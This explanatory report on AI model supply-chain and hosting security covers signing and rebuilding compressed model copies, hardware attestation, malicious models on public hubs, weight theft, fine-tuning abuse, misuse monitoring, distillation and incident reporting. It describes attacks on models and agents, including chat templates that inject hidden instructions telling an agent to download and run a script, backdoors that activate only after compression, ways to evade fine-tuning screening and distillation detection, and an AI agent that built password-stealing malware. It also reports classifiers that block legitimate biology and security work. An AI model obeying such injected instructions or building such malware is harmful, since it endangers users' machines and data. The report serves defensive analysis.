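Even if hashing takes several minutes, a firm that loads its model once a day has time for it, so the delay is a poor reason to skip verification. Faster methods matter mainly to hosts that start new copies of a model throughout the day as demand changes.

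### Why a signature on a compressed copy is not enough

A developer's signature on a model is not valid for a 4-bit copy made by a volunteer, and the volunteer's signature would show only who published the copy. Comparing hashes does not help either, because no one can work out the hash of an untampered 4-bit copy from the hash of the original. The only way to link the copy to the original with certainty is to repeat the compression and check whether the result is identical to the copy.

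To measure how often an outsider could do this, Liu and Tsai checked whether the public had access to four things for each of the 198 popular repositories: the source weights, the version of the compression software, the calibration file (statistics on which weights matter most) and details of the computer setup. None of the 198 had recorded enough. Nineteen of the model pages named the software version, but none named the compiler, the type of processor or the arithmetic settings used for compression. The GGUF format has no field for these details. By the more generous of two counts, outsiders could still obtain the main inputs, the source weights and any calibration file, for 148 of the repositories.

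The computer setup matters because of rounding. The compression program searches for the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the codes it stores. Liu and Tsai compressed the same weights on two types of computer with default settings and got different files for three of four formats. When they turned off the combined step, all four matched. The change made the model's predictions 0.06% worse, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

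They then tried to reproduce two files from each of four repositories. Using only what the model pages disclosed, they managed one of the eight. They next supplied two missing details:

- **The precision of each part of the model.** A file labelled "4-bit" may store some parts with more bits, and the label does not reveal which.
- **The arithmetic setting.** This determines whether the processor combines the multiplication and the addition.

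With both details, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and five on Arm processors. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the software, which adapts itself to the machine it is built on. They also tried to recreate a calibration file from the same text but could not, so a publisher has to supply the calibration file, not just the text.

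These results show that publishers disclose too little. They don't show that publishers misrepresent their copies. The trial covered only four repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most, so it is too limited to estimate how many copies outsiders could reproduce with better records. But it suggests that the missing information is short and easy to publish.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy: the hash of the original weights, the precision of each part, the calibration file, the computer setup, and other components such as the tokenizer. Independent groups could then rebuild the copy and record in a public log whether it matched. The software firm would only have to look up the result. This can work on a large scale for ordinary software, where automated tests can exactly rebuild more than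 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system. For popular models, a simpler solution is for the developer to compress the weights itself and sign the result.

An approximate comparison is a poor substitute for an exact one. Liu and Tsai tested a statistical method for distinguishing rounding differences from tampering. It caught many random changes but missed a few small, targeted ones that made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

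### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding a whole model takes time, so a checker might prefer to rebuild a few randomly chosen blocks and compare only those. Suppose a copy has 10,000 blocks and someone has altered 50 of them. Each random check has a 99.5% chance of landing on an unaltered block. The chance that 600 checks all miss is about

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the checker has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. The number of checks rises steeply as the alteration shrinks:

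| Altered blocks out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | About 60 |
| 50 | About 600 |
| 5 | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The last two figures assume the checker never picks the same block twice, which makes a noticeable difference once the sample covers much of the file.

Real models have far more blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million, and that finding one of 100 altered blocks would take about 810,000 checks. The checker would also have to download all the original weights to be sure of comparing the copy with genuine data, and might as well then rebuild the whole file. Someone planting a backdoor has good reason to change as little as possible, so sampling is least effective against the tampering that people worry about most. It is better suited to finding widespread damage, such as a faulty conversion.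 It also requires the same details about the compression as a full rebuild, because the checker needs them to know what an unaltered block should contain.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that a particular signer approved these exact files. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also does not show that the model is up to date. If the developer releases version 2 to correct a fault, version 1 still has a valid signature, so the recipient has to check separately for newer versions and withdrawals.

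Signing doesn't protect against someone who poisons a model before the developer signs it. That person might be an employee, or an outsider who slips harmful examples into the training data. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. If ByteDance had signed those models afterwards, the signatures would still have passed every check.

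Poisoning can also defeat the proposal to rebuild compressed copies. *Mind the Gap* (2025) showed that a model can behave normally at full precision and become malicious only after someone compresses it. An honest volunteer who compressed such a model would publish a harmful copy, and independent rebuilders would confirm that it matched. Liu and Tsai, who discuss the attack, did not get it to work in a brief attempt on a small model, so it may be hard to repeat. Still, the software firm should run its safety tests on the exact compressed file it plans to use, instead of relying on the developer's tests of the original.

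Tests can miss a backdoor that only a particular phrase sets off, so the firm should also limit the harm a poisoned model could do, for example by blocking the CV tool's access to the retailer's other files.

### Proving which model a host is running

A firm that rents a model never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them. The host might serve a compressed copy to save money, or load the wrong version by mistake. Trusted hardware can provide evidence of what is running, through a process called attestation:

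1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the host's administrators and other software cannot read or change. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one.
2. The hardware hashes the software that starts in this area, and that software hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
3. The processor signs a report containing these hashes, using a key that is tied to the chip.
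4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those in the developer's signed manifest.

The customer should also send a random number for the processor to include in the report, so that the host cannot reuse an old report. The customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise the host could present a report from one machine and send the customer's requests to another.

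Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. Gan and Ghodsi note that Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Spoczynski and Melara designed their system around TDX Connect, Intel's technology for securely linking a protected virtual machine to a GPU, but listed hardware attestation as a future feature. Sharif says that no system in commercial use signs each answer to tie it to a particular version of a model. Attestation can show which model a machine has loaded, but the customer cannot yet prove afterwards which model gave a disputed answer.

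Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. Spoczynski and Melara list several possible attacks, including tampering with the chip's built-in software and extracting its keys by measuring how much power it uses. Like a signature, attestation identifies a model but does not show that it is safe.

The software firm should ask about attestation when it compares hosts. If none of them offers it, the firm can require the host to name the model version in the contract, and can regularly send the model a fixed set of test questions. A sharp change in the answers would suggest that the host has switched models, although a slightly compressed copy might go unnoticed.

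### Malicious and fake models on public hubs

Signing would protect a developer's files if someone broke into a hub and changed them, because the intruder would not have the developer's key. Such break-ins happen, as the hack of Hugging Face earlier in 2026 showed. But in several cases from that autumn, the attackers uploaded their own files and did not need to change anyone else's.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Fewer people than that may have been affected, since one person can download a model several times. The scan may also have missed some malicious models, since it can only find tricks that its author knows to look for.

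In all five models, the misuse was in the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. One account, timdedid, used templates that responded to a certain phrase by inserting a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The user would not see the instruction in the chat window.

Another account, Mir2k, hid a program for taking over Windows computers at the end of two model files. Software that runs GGUF models ignores anything after the weights, so the models worked normally. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November it changed the templates so that the models' replies included a request to run a command that would start the hidden program. Hugging Face has since disabled all five models, but one copy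 was still available on Ollama on 28 November.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security found many fakes of well-known models that attackers had uploaded to Hugging Face. One popular fake of Alibaba's Qwen2 contained no neural network and used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

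ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack by an AI agent. On 24 November the agent published a supposed version of Meta's Llama that had no weights and instead contained code for stealing passwords and keys. The code ran first on the agent's own machine and leaked its keys. Five hours later the same account published another model without weights, which triggered no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog, the security company that investigated, found no sign of real victims.

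A signature alone would not have stopped Mir2k or timdedid, because they could have signed their own files. Different precautions would have helped in each case:

| Case | What was wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | A program hidden after the weights, and a template changed later | Scanning the whole file, and staying on a version already checked |
| timdedid | Hidden instructions in the template | Comparing the template with the original developer's |
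| Fake Qwen2 | No model in the download | Downloading from the developer's own account |
| Fake Llama | Code in place of weights | Refusing to run code supplied with a model |

Using Safetensors, another common file format, can rule out one of these tricks, because the usual software for loading it, Düzgün notes, rejects a file with extra data at the end. But Safetensors models have chat templates too, usually in a separate file, so the software firm still has to check the template. Once it has approved a release, it should record the hash of every file and refuse to load any file whose hash differs. If the firm had approved a Mir2k model on 24 November, this rule would have blocked the altered template two days later, and the hidden program would not have run.

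## Guarding a hosted model and checking its customers

If the software firm in the example rents a model, it has to rely on the host, but the host has just as much reason to be careful about its customers. While the weights stay on its servers, the host can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and close an account. A thief who copies the weights escapes all these controls, so the host has to protect the weights first.

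### Who can read or change the weights

Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

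| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers |

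Each level adds to the measures of the level below it. SL1 includes multifactor login and a record of who has opened the weights. SL2 requires that the weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and that outsiders test the defences. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 therefore lets staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access.

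SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second. That is enough for a few hundred pages of text per second, but copying the weights would take about 23 days. A thief who used the whole connection would also block customers' answers, which somebody would probably notice. The limit works only if it covers every copy of the weights, including those that researchers experiment on and those at a cloud company.

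RAND's levels concern theft and do not directly measure how well a company prevents secret changes to the weights, such as the ByteDance intern might have made to a hosted model. To prevent such changes, the host should let very few people replace a model in service, require a second person's approval, and verify the signature each time a server loads the weights.

Customers have little information about how well developers meet these levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that AI companies do not publicly state which level they have reached. They have some reason for discretion, because details of their defences could help an attacker, but an outside assessor could confirm a level without revealing those details. A company's own claim would be much weaker evidence, since RAND warns that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and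 even controversial. RAND also offers its lists of measures as guidance, not as a standard for certification.

Work on the highest level is still at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first version of a standard for it. The methods behind a model are also worth stealing, as well as its weights, and an employee can sometimes pass them on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to these methods. A rival who had them would still have to pay for training, but could then build a model without the original's safeguards.

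### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them. The provider can therefore check the examples, the fine-tuned model and the requests people later send to it.

Screening the training data is a first step that catches careless customers and crude attempts at misuse. It is not enough alone, partly because harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, as described earlier. Screening programs also tend to judge examples one at a time, while the model learns from the whole set, so a thousand examples may each look acceptable and still teach the model to go along with any request. A determined customer can also disguise the data so that the program misses its meaning.

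The provider therefore has to test the finished model too, using the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses all 300 requests in the test. If it actually complied with 1% of such requests, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a model refuses all 300 test requests, that is good evidence that it complies with less than about 1% of similar requests. It is little evidence about kinds of request the tester did not think of, or about behaviour that only a secret phrase sets off. The provider should therefore keep running its usual filters on the fine-tuned model. The customer's data can change the model's weights but not a separate filter, although the model may have learned to disguise its answers in ways the filter misses.

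The number of times a customer can submit data also matters. If a harmful dataset has a 5% chance of passing all the checks, someone who submits 20 variations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, provided the attempts are independent. The provider should count each customer's failed submissions and have a person review the account after several. It can also limit fine-tuning to customers whose identity it has checked, or to less capable models.

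These checks would be useful to the software firm. Its old CVs would pass the screening, and the test afterwards would show whether training on them had weakened the model's refusals.

### Giving different customers different access

An identity check can confirm that a company exists and that the applicant works there, but not who will use the account afterwards or what they intend, so a provider has to decide how much a verified customer may do. Anthropic's models illustrate two approaches.

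Anthropic chose which customers could use Mythos Preview. It started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good model. According to Anthropic, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. The company was then adding about 150 organisations, subject to conditions.

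The number of flaws suggests that the head start was valuable, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic has also kept later models in the series restricted. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public in June and restricted what people could do with it. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request. If a classifier flags one, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series usually answers instead, and the user can see the change. Users can turn off this automatic fallback, in which case the conversation pauses and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

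For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's network to test it | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
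| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Writing secure code, installing updates, analysing existing malware | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It went further in biology, where it acknowledges that it blocked almost all questions at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

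Switching to a weaker model is a sensible compromise, because an honest user flagged by mistake usually gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But it is safe only if the weaker model cannot give dangerous help with the same request. Anthropic also does this lower in its model range, sending some of the riskier hacking requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. It does not do so for biology, where it considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5.

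A visible switch also lets an attacker see which wording to change. To make repeated attempts more expensive, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, including those blocked by its biology and distillation classifiers. It may therefore also charge biologists for legitimate requests that a classifier blocks by mistake.

Some jailbreaks will get past the classifiers, and a provider has to decide which ones need an urgent response. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely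 used software. In December 2021, this jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

This is a reasonable way to set priorities. But the provider that missed the jailbreak also scores it, so an outside reviewer should be able to challenge a low score.

### Monitoring accounts and banning customers

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces. Monitoring accounts over days or weeks can reveal patterns, such as many accounts sharing a payment card or a new account that immediately runs at full capacity.

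Serious misuse is rare, which makes even an accurate monitor produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are running harmful operations. Its monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

999,900 × 1% ≈ 9,999 honest customers.

If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would then exclude about 111 honest customers for every harmful one. Having a person review each account for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 180 hours. The provider should therefore use the monitor to choose accounts for review, and suspend accounts immediately only when waiting would be dangerous.

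On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two political influence campaigns. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes both. Russian operators secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, among other things. The Iranian operators used it to polish articles credited to seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

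OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators got around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Blocking a country therefore deters casual users much more than it deters government agents.

The bans show that OpenAI can detect at least some organised misuse. They do not show what share it detects, because nobody knows how many campaigns it missed. They also do not show how quickly it acts. The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, but the operators may not have used ChatGPT for the whole 15 months.

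OpenAI also saw only part of the Russian operators' work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material. The centre's staff wrote much of the published research themselves. The operators may also have used other companies' models, but the bans don't show whether they did. Closing the accounts also would not stop people who can work without AI. OpenAI observed that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

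Providers can fill some of the gaps by sharing information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report by Anthropic helped OpenAI link a campaign on Anthropic's models to an actor OpenAI had already banned. Without such reports, a banned customer can move to a competitor that doesn't know about the ban.

A provider can also estimate how much misuse it misses by hiring testers to imitate misuse without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 35 of 50 test accounts, its estimated detection rate for that kind of misuse is 70%. This is probably optimistic, since real operators may be better at hiding, but it would be more informative than a list of bans. Providers that publish such lists should publish these results too.

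### Distillation

A competitor may want to copy what a model can do instead of misusing it directly. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, removes poor answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the good ones. For each token t that the teacher wrote, the training tries to reduce

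−log q(t),

where q(t) is the probability that the student gave to that token. If the provider also reveals the probabilities p(t) behind the teacher's choices, the developer can reduce this sum over all possible tokens instead:

−Σ p(t) · log q(t)

The probabilities carry more information than the text alone. Suppose the teacher wrote "Prices rose" but gave "rose" a 70% chance and "increased" 30%. The probabilities show the student that both words fit, while the text shows only that "rose" was right. A provider can make distillation less efficient by withholding the probabilities and the model's private reasoning, but it still has to give customers the answers they pay for.

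Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes a safety problem when it transfers a hosted model's abilities into weights that anyone can download. The provider's filters do not cover the new model, and whoever trains it can leave the hosted model's refusals out of the training data.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. These terms bind the person who opened the account, who may be a reseller in another country. Before a provider can enforce them, it has to detect the distillation and identify who is behind it. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe how Chinese companies avoid being detected and identified. The companies spread their requests over direct accounts, cloud companies and resellers, and share premium subscriptions among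 teams of developers. They also use a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switch routes automatically if a provider blocks one.

Simple arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose a company wants five million answers of about 1,000 tokens each, or five billion tokens in total. If it uses 2,000 accounts for 100 days, each account sends only

5,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 100) = 25 requests a day.

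An ordinary office worker could send that many questions, so a limit on each account would not reveal the campaign. Providers have to look for similar questions across accounts. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records for the same reason.

They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful as training data. This could work against a competitor, but honest customers suspected by mistake would unknowingly receive worse answers. In the CV tool, the change might affect which applicants get an interview. Unless a provider has strong evidence about who is sending a suspicious request, it should refuse openly or switch visibly to another model.

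### The accusations against Chinese companies

The White House had already accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described their use of proxy accounts and jailbreaks. In September the three agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

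Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and it is not in itself illegal. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an analyst who says such beliefs are influencing American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

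There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers use American models' outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods for using these outputs. This evidence supports part of the accusation and does not come from the American government.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work is harder to accept. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone does not show how good the models would have been without distillation. Five billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the 15 trillion on which the example's developer trained its model. This small share does not refute the claim, because carefully chosen answers can improve a model much more per token than ordinary text. A fair test would train the same model with and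 without the distilled data.

Some of the details also need explaining. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025. They also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so the data could have contributed only to the last weeks of training. They list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but anyone can download it, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade any provider's controls.

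The main accusation may still be true despite these problems. Even if distillation is only one factor, providers should assume that competitors will collect their models' answers and that some of a hosted model's capabilities will eventually appear in open weights.

### When a cloud company resells the model

Many customers use a hosted model through a cloud company or an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. This can separate the company that understands the model's risks from the company that knows the customer. The arrangements vary with the contracts, but typically look like this:

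| How the customer gets the model | Who can see the requests | Who knows the customer | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Through a cloud company that runs the model | Cloud company, and the developer only if the contract allows it | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Through an aggregator | Aggregator and whichever host answers | Aggregator | Aggregator |

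A developer that notices distillation through an aggregator may see only the aggregator's own account. The three agencies add that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. The developer can then ask the aggregator to identify the customer, or it can block the aggregator, which also cuts off all the aggregator's honest customers. Anthropic faced a similar choice after the US government's June order on foreign users.

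Privacy promises can make misuse harder to detect. The retailer in the hiring example has good reason to insist that nobody outside the cloud company reads its applicants' CVs. If the cloud company agrees, the developer cannot examine the requests for misuse. If the cloud company also promises to delete each request immediately, an automatic filter can still block a dangerous one as it arrives, but nobody can look back for a pattern that developed over several weeks.

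The companies can reduce the conflict without giving the developer every conversation. The cloud company could run the developer's classifiers on its own servers, keep the scores but delete the text, and give each customer a code that does not reveal its name. If the scores for one code look suspicious, the developer asks the cloud company to investigate. The cloud company can then check the customer's identity and suspend only that account.

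A customer who uses two cloud companies would have two codes, so the developer could still miss a campaign spread across both services. The cloud companies could create matching codes from the customer's verified company number. But this would let the developer follow a customer across services, so the cloud companies should match codes only for accounts that a classifier has already flagged. Their contract with the developer should also state who pays for the monitoring and how quickly the cloud company must respond. Without a deadline, the cloud company alone decides how long to wait, even though it earns money from the customer.

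### Surveillance, cost and excluded researchers

All these controls require providers to know more about their customers than many people would like. Users ask models about illnesses, legal trouble and their employers. A provider that stores those conversations to look for misuse creates a record that a hacker might steal or a government might demand. Storing less text helps, as does letting staff read a conversation only after an automatic system has flagged it. But a provider could still use a classifier that looks for political opinions instead of malware. Providers should publish the categories they monitor, as Anthropic has done for cybersecurity, and let outside auditors check that they monitor nothing else.

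Strict controls are easier to justify for powerful models than for ordinary ones. They would be pointless for a model that anyone can download and run, and a small host might struggle to spare a year of staff time to review false alarms. A host can reasonably match its effort to the harm its most capable model could do. Even a host that offers only a weak model should be able to suspend a customer, because fraud does not require a strong one. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover most fraud, so a provider cannot rely on one good set of filters to stop every kind of misuse.

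The most serious objection to these restrictions is that they can exclude legitimate researchers and so reduce safety. Large companies were prominent among Project Glasswing's launch partners, while a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may have no security department to apply on their behalf. Fable 5's classifiers also block some routine work by professional network testers, and at launch they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic replies that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that broad blocking let it release the model for everything else. That is a good argument for starting cautiously, but it becomes weaker the longer a provider goes without offering honest specialists a way to get access.

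Researchers could use such a route without belonging to a large organisation. A university or a professional body could vouch for a researcher, who would get access to the blocked abilities for one project, with closer monitoring and an end date. The provider should give reasons for a refusal and have someone else hear any appeal. For the most dangerous work, the researcher could use the model on an offline computer that the provider controls.

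## Responding when alteration or misuse is discovered

When monitoring or a file check reveals a problem, somebody has to act on it quickly. CoSAI observes that when an incident spans several layers of an AI system, the response stalls unless specific people are already responsible for detection, containment and repair. The companies should therefore agree in advance on the steps and on who will carry out each one.

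### The steps and who answers for them

In the hiring example, the software firm runs the volunteer's 4-bit copy on its own server, so it is accountable for most of the response.

1. **Confirm which copy has the fault.** The software firm hashes the file on its server and compares the result with the hash it recorded when it approved the copy. If they match, the copy was already bad when it arrived. If they differ, somebody changed the file on the firm's own server, and the firm has a break-in or an insider to investigate as well. This step can take days if nobody recorded the hash.
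2. **Contain the harm.** The firm switches the tool off or returns to an earlier version it trusts. The retailer is accountable for no longer acting on the rankings, and it need not wait for the firm to agree that something is wrong. The person who notices a fault often has no authority to stop a service that customers pay for, so each company should name someone who can do so at any hour.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Each company is accountable for its own logs. The firm should also copy the suspect file, its chat template and its settings to storage that nobody can edit. Many systems delete logs automatically, so the first task is to turn that off.
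4. **Tell the others.** The firm warns its customers downstream, and the hub, the volunteer and the developer upstream. Companies tend to wait until they are certain of the cause. A first notice needs only the file's name and hash, the symptom, and a test that reproduces it.
5. **Notify the authorities.** This falls to the provider of the system, which is the software firm. Arguments about whether the incident is serious enough can use up much of the time allowed.
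6. **Repair the tool and its results.** The firm installs a sound copy and repeats its safety tests, which usually takes longer than the installation. If the original weights are at fault, the developer is accountable for correcting them. The retailer has to revisit decisions it made with the faulty rankings, which is easy to forget once the tool works again.
7. **Record what failed.** CoSAI gives governance staff the job of reviewing incidents and fixing recurring problems. Nobody is in a hurry once the service is back, so the review needs a fixed date.

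The response to misuse of an unaltered model follows the same order, but the first step is to identify the account instead of the file. Whoever runs the model is accountable for suspending that account. If a cloud company runs it, the developer can only ask the company to suspend the account.

Switching off a model leaves its file intact, but overwriting the file with a corrected version may destroy the only proof of what happened. Under the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A firm that keeps an exact copy of the faulty system can repair its service sooner without losing the evidence.

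### Rolling back a hosted model and recalling an open one

The host of a model can replace it for every customer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. This works only if the host has kept an earlier version without the fault. Customers' fine-tuned versions need separate attention, because the host trained them from the faulty weights and rolling back the original does not change them. The host can also cut off a single customer, who may then open an account elsewhere.

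The developer of an open-weight model has four weaker options:

- **Warnings** reach people who read the model's page or subscribe to its updates. A warning should give the hashes of the bad files, because other people may have renamed them.
- **Revoking a signature** is harder than it sounds. A developer that signed with a company certificate can have the certificate revoked, but that may cast doubt on every sound model it signed with the same one. With Sigstore there is nothing useful to revoke, since the certificate expired soon after signing and the public log is permanent. The developer can instead publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes, which helps only those whose software checks the list.
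- **Removal from a hub** stops new downloads from that page. The hub can search for identical copies by hash, but repackaging or recompressing a model changes the hash.
- **A replacement release** gives honest users something better to install. The developer should publish its own compressed copies at the same time, so that nobody has to wait for a volunteer to make them.

In the example, the developer never signed the volunteer's copy, so it has no signature to withdraw. It could still add the copy's hash to its list.

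All four options depend on the cooperation of whoever holds the copy. They work fairly well against a hidden backdoor, because the software firm wants it removed as much as the developer does, but they do almost nothing about someone who stripped a model's refusals on purpose and wants to keep the altered copy.

### Reporting deadlines

Four sets of rules are most likely to apply to a serious AI incident in Europe or the United States. Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are state laws on the most capable models.

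| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Customer misuse | Tampering by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Counts if the system contributes to a listed harm | Counts on the same condition |
| Code of Practice | Signatory with a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Counts if the model is involved in a listed harm | Theft of weights counts; changing a public copy counts only if listed harm follows |
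| SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Counts only if it leads to catastrophic harm | Counts if an unauthorised change to the weights causes death or injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developer of such models, to New York State | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |

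California and New York passed their laws recently, so a developer should check for amendments before relying on those two rows.

Misuse or tampering usually has to be reported only if it causes harm. If the software firm found the backdoor before any customer used the tool, none of the four would require a report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not depend on who caused the incident, so a provider must report it even if an outsider planted the fault.

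*How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidance by the law firm Olarte Moure, uses the looser wording "causes or may cause", which would include near misses, but the Act's wording takes precedence. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*), almost eight weeks after the Act's deadline.

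The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident. It has at most 15 days, which run from the day that it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The Act requires a deployer to tell the provider at once, and to report the incident itself if it cannot reach the provider. The wording does not make fully clear whose awareness starts the 15 days, so the software firm should count from the day the retailer noticed the incident. It can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later.

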